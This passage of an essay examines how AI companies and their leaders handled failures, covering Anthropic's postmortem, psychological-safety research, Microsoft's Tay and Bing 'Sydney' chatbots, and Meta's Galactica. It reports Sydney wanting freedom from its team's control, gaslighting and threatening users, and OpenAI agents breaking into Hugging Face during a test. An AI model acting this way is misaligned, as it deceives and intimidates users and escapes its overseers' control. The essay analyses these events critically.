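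However, the explanation covers only the engineering. Anthropic doesn't discuss whether understaffing, the pace of releases or commercial pressure played any part. These factors may have been irrelevant, but readers can't tell. By contrast, Reason reports that British Airways had a standard category for organisational factors, including commercial pressure, when it analysed its pilots' confidential reports in the 1990s.

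Anthropic listed specific actions but gave no owners or deadlines. It had already added tests for unexpected characters, replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, and developed more sensitive evaluations. It promised to run quality checks continuously on its live systems and to build better tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy. It may well have assigned these tasks and set dates internally, but outsiders can't check whether it finished them on time.

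Anthropic credits Sam McAllister as the writer of the postmortem and thanks six colleagues by name, but doesn't describe any formal review. The postmortem circulated very widely. In *Anthropic*, a post on his software blog, Simon Willison was very glad to have the detail, although he thought the company's reputation for reliability had suffered notably.

We don't know what Anthropic's own employees concluded. They could see that the company had published an embarrassing account without looking for a culprit. But the account described no executive's decision, so they could not learn from it how the company would treat a failure that began with one.

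### Does "blameless" protect executives?

A blameless postmortem spares executives from blame as well as engineers, which may benefit executives whose decisions caused the failure. Executives decide when to launch a model, how many people test it and how closely to follow a competitor's schedule. In a blameless review, engineers can write candidly about their own mistakes, and executives can praise them for it, without anyone discussing the launch date. Dekker pointed out that an account of an accident can protect elite interests.

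The assumption of good faith is also more generous to executives than to engineers. Google asks its engineers to assume that everyone did the right thing with the information they had. That is sensible for an engineer who had four minutes to react, but an executive may have had weeks to decide and a written warning from the safety team.

But the system includes executive decisions. The people running a postmortem can record that the company set the launch date before the tests were finished, ask why that seemed reasonable, and make the chief executive responsible for changing the practice. Dekker insisted that blame-free does not mean accountability-free. He favoured forward-looking accountability, in which the organisation asks who is responsible for making the necessary changes. Neither that idea nor a just culture exempts senior people. An executive who knowingly skipped a required safety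 review would have to answer Reason's question about violating procedures, just as a pilot would.

In principle the reply is right, but somebody has to write the awkward sentence about the launch date, and that person probably works for the executive concerned. Google encourages senior managers to take part in reviewing postmortems. This shows employees that the managers care, but it also makes it easier for the managers to soften anything about themselves. Aviation solved this problem by having NASA collect the reports. An AI company could similarly give the review to people who don't answer to whoever approved the launch, such as a board committee or an outside investigator.

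The substitution test is weak when the head of any rival company would have launched on the same day with the same information. It clears the executive who did launch, but it would also clear the rest of the industry. The cause would be competition between companies, which no single company can fix with its own postmortem.

### Do postmortems prevent repeat incidents?

Google says "with confidence" that its postmortem culture has given it fewer outages, and in a later chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, it makes a similar claim based on experience. It gives no figures for either claim. Google has also worked on reliability in many other ways, so it would be hard to say how much of any improvement came from postmortems.

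Aviation has some data on incident reporting, though not on postmortems. British Airways told its crews in the 1990s that it would not normally discipline anyone over an incident they reported. According to Reason, the number of reports classed as severe or high risk fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and the airline classified the reports itself.

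Reason also cites a Swedish study with less favourable results, mainly of accidents to individual workers. After a reporting scheme began, employees suggested more improvements, but the accident rate did not fall significantly. In a follow-up, after the researchers trained employees to recognise and interpret critical incidents, injuries became 56% less severe, but accidents were as frequent as before.

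This is weak evidence that postmortems stop failures from recurring, and none of it involves AI. A company could get better evidence with fairly little effort by recording whether it completed each action and whether the same cause recurred. For a model, it would first have to decide what counts as a repeat. If one version flatters users because of a badly chosen reward, and the next does so because of a careless system prompt, the engineers could reasonably record two unrelated bugs even though users would see the same failure twice.

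## Do people report more problems when leaders do not punish bad news?

A postmortem requires someone to report the problem first. Reason and Allspaw both argued that people report more when they don't expect punishment. The best-known evidence comes from a study designed to show something else.

In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson, now a professor at Harvard Business School, joined a team that was counting medication errors in hospitals. She expected nursing units with better leadership and teamwork to have fewer errors. The workplace research website Psych Safety describes her design in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper. For six months, investigators looked for errors in eight units at two hospitals by checking patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and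 pharmacists about their units, and 159 replied.

The investigators found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. Units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more errors, with a correlation of 0.74 (0 means the two rankings were unrelated, and 1 means they matched perfectly). Edmondson checked whether sicker patients in the better-led units explained the result, and they did not.

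She concluded that staff in these units were probably more willing to talk about errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error figures, observed all eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit that was clearly out of place. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and a nurse who had made an error in one of them felt she was treated "like a two-year-old who had been bad". Managers in the more open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff.

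The most telling result is in a note to the paper, where Edmondson separated the errors by how they were discovered. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with the manager's coaching, while errors that also showed up in the charts had a correlation of 0.31, which was not statistically significant. This is roughly what we would expect if good managers mainly affected reporting. But with only eight units, the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance, and Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate actual errors from detected ones.

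### Why a low count proves little

The number of reported problems is the number of problems multiplied by the share that people report. As an invented example, suppose two teams testing models at an AI company each find 40 problems a month.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found by testers | 40 | 40 |
| Share reported | 75% | 20% |
| Reports | 30 | 8 |
| Problems the company never hears about | 10 | 32 |

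An executive who saw only the reports would think that Team A had nearly four times as many problems. Even if Team B's testers found 100 problems and reported 20, Team B would still look better. Now suppose the executive rebukes Team A for its numbers, and its testers start reporting only 30% of what they find. Reports fall from 30 to 12, and the executive can announce a 60% improvement even though the testers are still finding just as many problems.

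To judge how many problems exist from the number of reports, a company needs to estimate the share that people report. An AI company could do this by planting 20 known faults in a test version of a model, which a hospital couldn't do with patients. If testers reported 15 of the faults, or 75%, then 30 reports of other problems would suggest that about 40 exist. This works only if the planted faults resemble real ones and the testers don't know about the exercise.

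The same ambiguity affects published research. In *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, Vogus and Sutcliffe studied 1,033 nurses in 78 hospital units. Units with more careful working habits reported fewer medication errors, particularly where nurses trusted their manager. If trust makes people report more, the actual difference in errors must be even larger than the reported one. But we can't tell from the reports alone whether nurses in those units made fewer errors or just reported fewer of them.

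Evidence that doesn't depend on reporting is more reassuring. In American hospitals where staff felt less shame and blame over mistakes, quality indicators also tended to show fewer signs of potential harm to patients. Frontline staff's view of the safety climate predicted these indicators, but senior managers' view did not. This suggests that an executive's belief that everyone feels free to speak is weak evidence that they do.

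### Does it hold outside hospitals?

Edmondson's next major study, published in 1999, used survey responses from 427 members of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She measured psychological safety, a team's shared belief that speaking up is safe, with statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". Managers outside the teams rated how well each team learned, for example by seeking information and improving how it worked.

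Psychological safety correlated at 0.80 with team members' ratings of their own learning and at 0.60 with the outsiders' ratings. The second figure is more convincing because a cheerful team may rate itself highly on everything. Teams within the same company also differed a great deal, so the chief executive's conduct can't be the only thing that matters.

In *Psychological Safety*, Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017) combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. After correcting for measurement error, they found that individuals' psychological safety correlated at 0.62 with learning behaviour and 0.52 with sharing information, but only 0.31 with voice, the researchers' term for speaking up with concerns or suggestions. Voice is the closest of these to reporting a problem, and psychological safety accounts for about a tenth of the variation in it.

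Their result on leaders is less reliable than it looks. Good relations with a leader had a correlation of 0.45 with psychological safety when the same people rated both, but 0.29 when different people did. For groups, the correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.15. Only 13% of all the correlations they collected used different sources. All 217 studies in a later review relied on what people said about themselves rather than on observed behaviour, according to Psych Safety's *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*.

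A study of 54 Belgian nursing teams comes closer to showing what leaders teach by their conduct. Hannes Leroy and colleagues examined whether head nurses' actions matched what they told staff about safety, and looked at error reporting six months later, according to Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk*. Teams whose head nurses acted as they spoke felt safer, which went with more reported errors, but also gave safety a higher priority, which went with fewer. This fits Schein's theory well, but the researchers didn't assign head nurses to behave either way, so some other difference between the teams may explain it.

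Edmondson argued in Harvard Business Review that a team can make it safe to admit failure and still have high standards. Managers often worry that people will stop trying if nobody gets punished, which she called a "false dichotomy". Frazier and colleagues provide some support for her view. They found that psychological safety correlated with performance at 0.40 when supervisors or others judged it, but at only 0.07 when the measures were objective. So there is little sign that safety makes people lazy or that it raises measurable output.

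Together, these studies indicate that people probably report more problems when they don't expect punishment. They don't show how much more, and none measured what happened after a leader responded well or badly to a particular failure.

### Why people stay silent under kind managers

Removing punishment may not be enough to get people to report problems. Edmondson and James Detert interviewed more than 230 employees of a large high-tech company about times they had or hadn't spoken up. Edmondson recounts in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety* that employees withheld ideas for improvement as well as bad news, and could stay silent even where managers meant well.

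Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, traced much of this silence to beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They identified five, four of which Agility Visual, a software vendor, illustrates with examples:

- Whoever helped create a process will probably take offence if someone suggests changing it.
- You shouldn't raise a problem unless you have clear solutions or solid data.
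- Raising a problem in front of your boss's superiors makes your boss look bad.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of the group without warning.
- Speaking up damages your career.

People may hold these beliefs without feeling afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that silence can come from "a sense of inappropriateness". A promise not to fire an employee won't help much if she thinks it would be rude to question a colleague's work.

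Some of the beliefs may also be correct. Managers tend to respond more defensively to a concern raised in front of an audience than to one raised in private. The beliefs also seem hard to change. They stayed largely the same in experiments that primed people with fear or anger. If employees bring these beliefs from earlier jobs, a chief executive is unlikely to change them by handling one incident graciously.

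It is unclear how much these beliefs affect behaviour. *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations* (Starbuck, 2016) tested the theory on 1,032 employees, and few of the theory's predictions held when supervisors rated how much people spoke up. These ratings are imperfect because supervisors can't see what an employee decided not to say, but the result is still a reason not to rely entirely on people's explanations of their own silence.

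Employees also keep quiet because they expect nothing to change. Detert, Ethan Burris and David Harrison surveyed 439 full-time employees, and 42% withheld information when they had little to gain or something to lose by sharing it, according to a reader's summary, *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence* by someselectedstories. Leaders who thank employees for bad news but don't act on it may therefore hear as little of it as leaders who respond by shouting.

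### Learning from small failures

If people report problems, most reports will be about small ones. Sim Sitkin, an organisational researcher, argued in 1992 that companies should value small failures, because success makes people complacent and large failures make them defensive. He thought a failure was most useful when it came from a planned action with an uncertain outcome, its scale was modest, people acted and responded quickly, and they knew the area well enough to understand what happened.

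Edmondson uses a similar standard in Lean Blog's *Amy Edmondson on Psychological Safety* (2020). She asks people to do the available research before an experiment, have a reason for it and limit its size. One example from the conversation is an airport's fashionable signs, which travellers couldn't read. Testing the signs with a few travellers could have revealed the problem before the airport put them up everywhere. If the designers skipped that test, they can't excuse the result as a learning experience.

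Mark Cannon and Edmondson argued in 2005 that organisations rarely learn from small failures because it is difficult to notice failures, analyse them and experiment deliberately. The analysis is hard even when everyone is honest. Expert readers of mammograms miss 10–15% of tumours, so you can learn almost nothing about a doctor from one miss. Kim Adcock, the radiology chief at Kaiser Permanente in Colorado, collected years of records and gave each doctor a chart of their errors. The doctors could then see whether their error rates were unusual and go back to the images they had misread. Developers need the same sort of record for a model's occasional errors.

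People usually work around small failures instead of reporting them. Anita Tucker and Edmondson studied nurses in nine hospitals and found that each nurse ran into almost one problem an hour, such as missing supplies. In 93% of cases the nurse made a quick fix and moved on, sometimes by taking supplies from the next unit, which then ran short. Only 7% of responses counted as trying to address the cause, though the researchers included cases where a nurse just mentioned the problem to someone who might be able to act. The nurses were dedicated and their hospitals had a good reputation for nursing, but the nurses didn't have time, and their profession admired people who coped alone.

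Near misses are particularly easy to misread. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, participants rated a manager who had made questionable decisions on a spacecraft project. When the mission escaped disaster by luck, they rated the manager about as favourably as when it simply succeeded, and much more favourably than when it failed. People who knew about earlier near misses were also more willing to take a risk.

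This isn't completely irrational, since surviving a danger is some evidence that it isn't always fatal, but the evidence is weak. If a known flaw causes a disaster in 5% of launches, the chance of ten launches in a row without one is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A team with ten good launches may feel it has proved the doubters wrong when it has only had fairly ordinary luck.

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found evidence against relying on small failures for lessons. In a 2010 study of organisations that launch rockets into orbit, they used each organisation's past successes and failures to predict how its later launches would go. Organisations learned more from failure than from success, and the lessons lasted longer, but they learned more from large failures than from small ones. A satellite in a slightly wrong orbit is easier to explain away than an exploded rocket, which gets everyone's attention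 and a thorough investigation.

This is a problem for Sitkin's advice in practice, but it doesn't show that small failures contain less information. Organisations may learn little from them because they don't investigate them. A company that wants to learn from small failures has to give them more attention than they naturally attract, and whether it does depends largely on its leaders.

### Small failures at an AI company

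At an AI company, a small failure might be a tester's feeling that a model has become oddly eager to please, a training run in which reward rises for no obvious reason, or an evaluation that the model fails one day and passes the next after someone adjusts the test. None of these would make the news, and each has an innocent explanation that may well be true.

The people who notice problems with a model often have little authority. The tester may be a contractor, and the engineer watching the training run may have joined a few months ago. Whoever runs the evaluation would have to tell the colleagues who built the model that it isn't ready. All of them would face the belief that people need solid data before raising a problem, and a tester's unease falls far short of that. In April 2025, some OpenAI testers felt that an update to GPT-4o was slightly off before its release.

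There is a little evidence that leaders can help people raise concerns they are unsure about. Edmondson cites a study by Enno Siemsen and colleagues, which found that psychological safety helped people in manufacturing and service companies speak up even when they weren't confident in what they knew. A head of post-training could, for example, ask testers what bothers them and accept "I don't know, it just seems strange" as an answer.

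A launch date makes it harder to report problems. Nobody has studied the effect inside the leading AI companies, but the hospital research suggests that an engineer with three days left will probably restart a training run that is behaving strangely and intend to look into it later, much as the nurses borrowed supplies. Raising a concern is also harder because colleagues may lose weeks of work over what turns out to be nothing. The team may start asking the doubter to prove that the model is unsafe, instead of asking whether anyone has shown that it is safe. If the company then launches and nothing terrible happens, colleagues will be less willing to listen to the next person with a doubt.

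There appears to be no published study, including in 2025 and 2026, that measures psychological safety at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Character.AI or the AI divisions of Google, Meta and Microsoft. The closest evidence is Google's four-year internal study of its teams, which became widely known in 2016. Edmondson reports that it found psychological safety to be the most important factor in high-performing teams. But the study predates Google's chatbots and was about how well teams worked, so it doesn't show whether people at Google DeepMind now report problems with models. Edmondson also mentions a study of 170 scientists at six Irish research centres, which found that trust in top management fostered psychological safety. Scientists are a better comparison for AI researchers than nurses are, but that study was about their engagement with their work rather than whether they reported problems.

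### What if the failures don't stay small?

Sitkin's conditions include a modest scale, and Edmondson tells people to limit the size of an experiment. Both assume that someone can set the limit in advance. This is reasonable when a company releases a flawed chatbot to a few hundred people. Once it releases the same model to hundreds of millions, they all get the flaw at the same time, and a tendency to flatter that seemed harmless in testing can reach people in a mental health crisis.

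Even a failure during testing may not be small. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test, where a company is supposed to have its failures, when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. As models become more capable, developers have less reason to assume that a failed experiment will stay inside the laboratory. For this reason, some people who work on AI policy, including David Robinson, argue against relying on trial and error.

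Psychological safety is still useful when a failure can't be reversed, perhaps more so, because an early warning may be the only chance to prevent it. But the warning helps only if it changes a decision before the launch or test, and it can't do that if leaders wait for a failure to confirm that the tester was right.

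## What did Microsoft's leaders say when Bing's chatbot turned hostile?

Microsoft's leaders have had to explain two abusive chatbots, Tay in 2016 and Bing's in 2023. After the Bing failure, the company's chief technology officer said such behaviour was impossible to discover in the lab. But users in India had already complained on Microsoft's support forum about an earlier version of the chatbot.

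### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24. Within about 16 hours it was posting racist and sexual messages, according to Fast Company, and Microsoft took it offline.

Microsoft's first statement about Tay played down the problem. It called Tay a machine learning project, admitted that some of its responses were inappropriate and added, "We're making some adjustments", as Mollman recalled in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (2023). Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a senior Microsoft executive, published a much better account, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He apologised, admitted "a critical oversight" and took full responsibility for not foreseeing what had happened. He also blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. This was fair, because Twitter users did provoke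 Tay on purpose, but Lee never explained what the vulnerability was, so developers elsewhere could learn little from his account.

Lee also said Microsoft had been confident because XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, had done well with about 40 million users. The company wanted to try something similar in a very different culture, but XiaoIce's success was poor evidence of how Americans on Twitter would treat a chatbot. Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, Microsoft accidentally released it again during testing, and it tweeted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

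Lili Cheng ran the lab that built Tay and was still running it when Fast Company profiled her. She told the magazine that her projects had all tended to be "high risk, and ambiguous". Microsoft reposted the start of the profile on its own news site. Employees could see that the company had neither fired Cheng nor kept her out of public view, much as IBM's staff could see that Watson had kept the young executive whose mistakes had cost the company money. If Schein is right, they would have learned more about Microsoft's attitude to failed experiments from this than from Lee's apology.

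Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in a February 2023 podcast interview that the company's lesson from Tay was to get serious about safety and ethics, not "we should never do this again" (Mollman, *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*, 2023). Microsoft had written principles for AI and tried to build them into its work, so when its partner OpenAI offered it a powerful new model, Scott said, "we didn't have as much of that resistance as you would imagine".

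This is indirect evidence about staff, because an executive was describing what other people thought. It also leaves unclear whether employees raised fewer objections because they trusted the new procedures or because having procedures made objections harder to justify. But the interview came out before Bing's hostile replies became a scandal, so Scott wasn't yet defending the launch against them.

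### The first week of the new Bing

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited number of people access to a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's model. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had written that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied its potential harms before release, as Semafor noted. Users soon began sharing hostile replies. Willison (2023) collected several in *Bing* on 15 February, including one that said the chatbot would not harm the user unless the user harmed it first.

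The best-known conversation took place the evening before, when Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, spent two hours with the chatbot. As Roose described in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), he asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of ourselves we hide. It replied that it was tired of the Bing team controlling it and wanted to be alive. Later it said its name was Sydney, which was Microsoft's internal codename. It declared its love for Roose and insisted that he was unhappily married. When he asked for help buying a rake, the chatbot listed some things to consider and then went back to talking about love.

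Microsoft published its account of the week the night before Roose's column appeared. In Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, the Bing team wrote that 71% of users' ratings of its answers were positive and that people were enjoying the chatbot as "social entertainment". It admitted that in conversations of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that didn't fit its "designed tone". The team proposed two causes:

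- Long conversations confuse the model about which question it is answering.
- The model sometimes copies the tone in which people address it.

The second cause doesn't explain Roose's experience very well. He had pushed the chatbot to discuss dark subjects, but it kept declaring its love when he tried to change the subject. Scott told Roose in an interview that he didn't know why the chatbot had done this.

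The post was a learning response in that the team named causes and suggested fixes. It was also minimising, because they told readers that the behaviour took a lot of prompting and that most of them wouldn't run into it. Most users probably didn't, and GeekWire's reporter, who used the new Bing every day, thought the press was paying too much attention to unusual cases. But a high approval rating is little evidence against a rare and serious fault, since a chatbot could threaten one user in a thousand and still please nearly everyone else.

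### Was it impossible to discover in the lab?

Scott told Roose he was glad the conversation was happening in the open. "These are things that would be impossible to discover in the lab," he said. This is the usual argument for iterative deployment, and Lee made a similar one after Tay, when he wrote that developers often have to work on AI with many people in public.

On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney. Gupta said it became rude after being compared with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you." A Microsoft customer service representative wrote that she wasn't sure she understood the post and asked whether it was about Bing. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely.

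Mollman couldn't confirm that Gupta's quotations were authentic, but they closely resemble the replies other people received in February. In *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, Willison (2023) saw the same arguing and gaslighting in both.

Microsoft first told Digital Trends that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature it had begun testing "more than a year ago". It then told The Verge, a technology news site, that the tests had begun in India in late 2020. In both statements, the company added that insights from the tests had helped inform the new Bing. Microsoft didn't comment on Gupta's conversation when Mollman asked about it.

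Mikhail Parakhin ran Microsoft's advertising and web services. According to Semafor, he tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but later conceded that the Bing team seemed to have missed some complaints.

These answers are hard to reconcile. If the Indian tests informed the new Bing and included complaints like Gupta's, Microsoft knew about the hostility before the launch. If the complaints never reached the Bing team, the company missed a serious problem its Indian users had reported. The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* supports the first possibility, reporting that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive replies, some dating back to November. Perhaps some engineers knew about the hostility and Parakhin didn't.

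The complaints from India support Scott's general view that the public finds problems that testers miss, since Gupta wasn't in a lab either. A small test also wouldn't have shown how often the new model would behave this way, which a preview in 169 countries could help measure. But Scott was talking about discovering the behaviour, and Microsoft's users had already done that. The company didn't need the public to investigate it further and could have paid a few testers to argue with the chatbot for two hours.

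Jordi Ribas, who ran search and AI at Microsoft, wrote in the company's *Building the New Bing* that his team had learned more from real users in two weeks than from several months in the lab. This claim is more careful and easier to believe than Scott's, and it leaves open the possibility that the lab could have found the problem.

### A cause that Microsoft left out

In an April 2026 interview with Latent Space, a podcast about AI engineering, Parakhin described another possible cause. He said that it "wasn't by accident that, uh, Sydney was Sydney". His team had put a lot of effort into shaping the chatbot's personality, drawing on his experience with Alice, a digital assistant at the Russian company Yandex. They wanted it to be polite but a little edgy, because they had found that this "draws people in". He also recalled early users in India complaining that the chatbot was gaslighting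 them, although in 2023 he had said that nobody complained.

Microsoft could still truthfully say that it didn't intend the tone of the worst replies, since an edgy personality isn't the same as a threatening one. Parakhin was also telling a funny story from memory at the end of a long interview about something else. But if he is right, the first-week post left out a product decision that probably mattered. Both causes that Microsoft published involve users' behaviour, either talking for too long or setting the wrong tone, while a deliberately edgy personality would have implicated Parakhin's own organisation.

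The history of the models makes the personality a slightly more plausible cause. Parakhin said the first Sydney ran on a model Microsoft had built with the chipmaker NVIDIA, not on one of OpenAI's. Microsoft began testing a version with an early GPT-4 in India in the winter of 2022, according to *Sydney (Microsoft)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. This was presumably the Indian release that Rosie Campbell testified about in the Musk trial. It is unclear which model Gupta was using. If it was the older one, two different models with the same codename produced similar abuse, and the personality is one thing they may have had in common. If it was GPT-4, Microsoft had an even clearer warning about the product it was preparing to launch.

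### Shorter conversations

Microsoft's main change was to limit users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, which it announced in another *The new Bing & Edge* post. A turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, users had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's context.

In the same announcement, Microsoft said that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Even if it was counting questions and replies separately, those conversations had at least 25 questions, well past the 15 at which it had said trouble could start. So probably more than 1% of conversations were long enough to be at risk. Most of them may have been pleasant, but testers should have expected people to have conversations that long.

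The limits were a sensible emergency measure because they prevented the long conversations in which Microsoft had seen the problem, but they didn't make the model less likely to turn hostile if a conversation did run long. Users disliked the limits, and Microsoft soon raised them to 6 turns per session and 60 per day and said it intended to bring back longer chats (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*). By 8 March the limits were 10 and 120, according to Digital Trends (2023). Yusuf Mehdi, the executive who presented the new Bing at its launch, explained that engineers' steady progress on quality had given the company confidence. Microsoft also let users choose between precise, balanced and creative tones.

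Microsoft gave no rate for hostile replies in its first-week post or its announcement of the limits. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the model had improved by March or Microsoft had become more willing to take the risk.

Microsoft had withdrawn its earlier chatbot Tay within a day, but it kept Bing's chatbot online. This was defensible, because Tay was abusing people in public, whereas Bing's worst replies went to users who had joined a preview. Employees may still have noticed that the company would no longer take a chatbot offline just because it was hostile.

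### Brad Smith on CBS

Smith gave the most minimising account in an interview for CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. He said the chatbot had "jumped the guardrails" after a user prompted it for two hours with a kind of conversation that Microsoft "did not anticipate". Engineers fixed the problem within 24 hours, and he asked how many problems in life people can fix in less than a day. He denied that Microsoft had released the chatbot too soon. He also thought regulation was inevitable and that there would be a race to the bottom without laws.

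The engineers acted quickly once the problem was in the New York Times. But Roose's column came 85 days after Gupta's post, so Smith's 24 hours measures how fast Microsoft responded to bad publicity. Microsoft should also have anticipated the conversation, because after Tay it knew as well as any company that chatbots generally tend to misbehave when users provoke them. Semafor's reporter could forgive executives for missing a few forum posts, but not for overlooking that tendency.

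Microsoft's leaders sounded as if they were learning, and they changed the product within days. They didn't blame any employee, and thanked the users who had tested the chatbot's limits. But Microsoft's public explanations didn't discuss why a complaint on the company's own forum got no useful answer, which a good postmortem would also have asked. In May, Microsoft (2023) still described what it had learned from the preview as critical to Bing's success.

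### What the Bing team concluded

Almost no evidence shows what ordinary members of the Bing team concluded from the episode. About two weeks after the launch, when the criticism was still recent, Ribas publicly gave them "a huge thank you" and praised their tenacity and creativity. They may have taken this as a sign that he would stand by them, but they may equally have concluded that he cared more about the launch than about the complaints, or have been too busy to read his message.

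Ribas was also quite open about an argument within the team. Some members wanted to keep the traditional search page and add the chatbot's answers to it, while others wanted to make search conversational. He plotted both camps' example queries on a graph and decided that each was partly right. He doesn't say in his post whether anyone thought the chatbot wasn't ready, which would be much more useful for judging whether team members felt able to object.

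Parakhin's podcast interview is the fullest later account by someone who worked on Sydney, but he was one of the leaders. He mentioned that Andrew McNamara, Sydney's first development lead, now works with him at Shopify, an e-commerce company. At least one engineer was therefore apparently willing to work with him again, though this doesn't show what McNamara thought of Microsoft's response. Parakhin said he had "lots of good memories" of Sydney. He concluded that a slightly edgy chatbot attracts people, and he expected other developers to try the approach again.

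## How did Meta's leaders answer the criticism of Galactica?

In November 2022, Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica, its AI model for scientists, after three days of criticism. The company's statement thanked people for their feedback, but its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accused them of misusing the model.

### Three days in November

Galactica was a language model for science that Meta built with Papers with Code, its website for finding the code behind machine learning papers. Meta trained it on 48 million papers, textbooks and other reference texts. The demo opened on 15 November. Meta advertised that Galactica could summarise academic papers, solve maths problems and write encyclopaedia articles. LeCun tweeted that it would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything" from whatever text a user typed.

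Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, tried Galactica and found that in every case the output "was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative", VICE reported. The model cited papers that didn't exist and sometimes credited them to real researchers. Black feared that such text would slip into journals and that other scientists would then copy the false citations. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, said that 85% of Galactica's article about him was incorrect, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). Other researchers complained that the demo returned nothing for "racism" or "AIDS", probably because of its filters.

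Meta took the demo down on 17 November, but researchers could still get the models. Withdrawing the demo protected casual users from being misled, but it would not have stopped a technically skilled person from producing fake papers, which was much of what worried Black.

### "Happy?"

In its official statement on Twitter, Meta wrote, "We appreciate the feedback we have received so far from the community", and announced that it had paused the demo. The statement was polite, but Meta named no cause and promised no change, so it was hardly a learning response. LeCun tweeted that the demo was offline and added, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" He also approvingly linked to a post telling Marcus that people like him had "abused the model and misrepresented it". This was a blaming response, because LeCun attributed the withdrawal to the critics rather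 than to anything Meta had built or decided.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, objected in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022) that Meta, not Marcus, had decided to remove the demo. LeCun replied in the comments that the Galactica team was so distraught by the reaction that it took the demo down itself, and that neither Meta's publicists nor the managers of FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, made the decision. He said he found some of the criticism informative but felt compelled to defend his colleagues against critics who had accused them of bad intentions.

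That makes his tweet easier to sympathise with. But LeCun also said the demo was meant to let people try Galactica, find weaknesses and give feedback, and then complained that they had given it prompts such as "the benefits of antisemitism". He compared this to calling for a ban on kitchen knives because people can stab each other with them. Gelman answered that typing in nasty prompts is a way of finding weaknesses. He was right, and the knife comparison fails because someone who tries such a prompt and reports the result hasn't harmed anyone. LeCun now described Galactica as a "super predictive keyboard", which was much more modest than what he had promised on the day of the launch.

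### Did the critics exaggerate?

LeCun had a reasonable case against Galactica's critics. Every output carried a warning that it might be unreliable and that language models are prone to "hallucinate text", according to AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science*. Marcus had nevertheless called Galactica a possible tipping point for misinformation. On 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also stated falsehoods with confidence, and it gained an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. By 2024, LeCun was arguing that language models had helped scientific publishing rather than hurting it (Naik, 2024).

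Two differences weaken the comparison with ChatGPT. OpenAI was offering a general chatbot, whereas Meta had advertised a tool for scientific work, where an invented reference is a serious fault. OpenAI had also post-trained ChatGPT to follow instructions, which Galactica's team had not yet done with its model. Black could still be right about Galactica's errors, even though ChatGPT's popularity shows that people will tolerate many errors in a useful product.

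Ross Taylor, who led the research on Galactica, doubted that post-training would have saved it. He thought Meta had too much "reputational baggage", since people still associated the company with the 2016 American election. LeCun also complained of prejudice against anything connected with Meta. They may both be right, but if Meta's reputation was bound to affect how people received the demo, that was a reason to test it more carefully before the launch.

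### What the team concluded

Taylor explained the failure much better than LeCun or the official statement did. In comments that Willison (2023) quoted a year later, Taylor said that Galactica had an eight-person team, about a tenth the size of other language model teams at the time. He said the team was overstretched and released a base model (one without post-training) "without checks". They had assumed that people would use it in good faith, given four disclaimers about hallucination, and Taylor admitted that "we should have known better".

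After leaving Meta, Taylor was more defiant. In Lambert's *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, he called the criticism "obviously overblown", though he also thought his team had taken far too much risk. Meta did not consider language models a priority in 2022, and the team wanted to get ahead of OpenAI, which he guessed had 200 people. They released the demo to learn quickly what scientists would ask, though they knew it might be premature.

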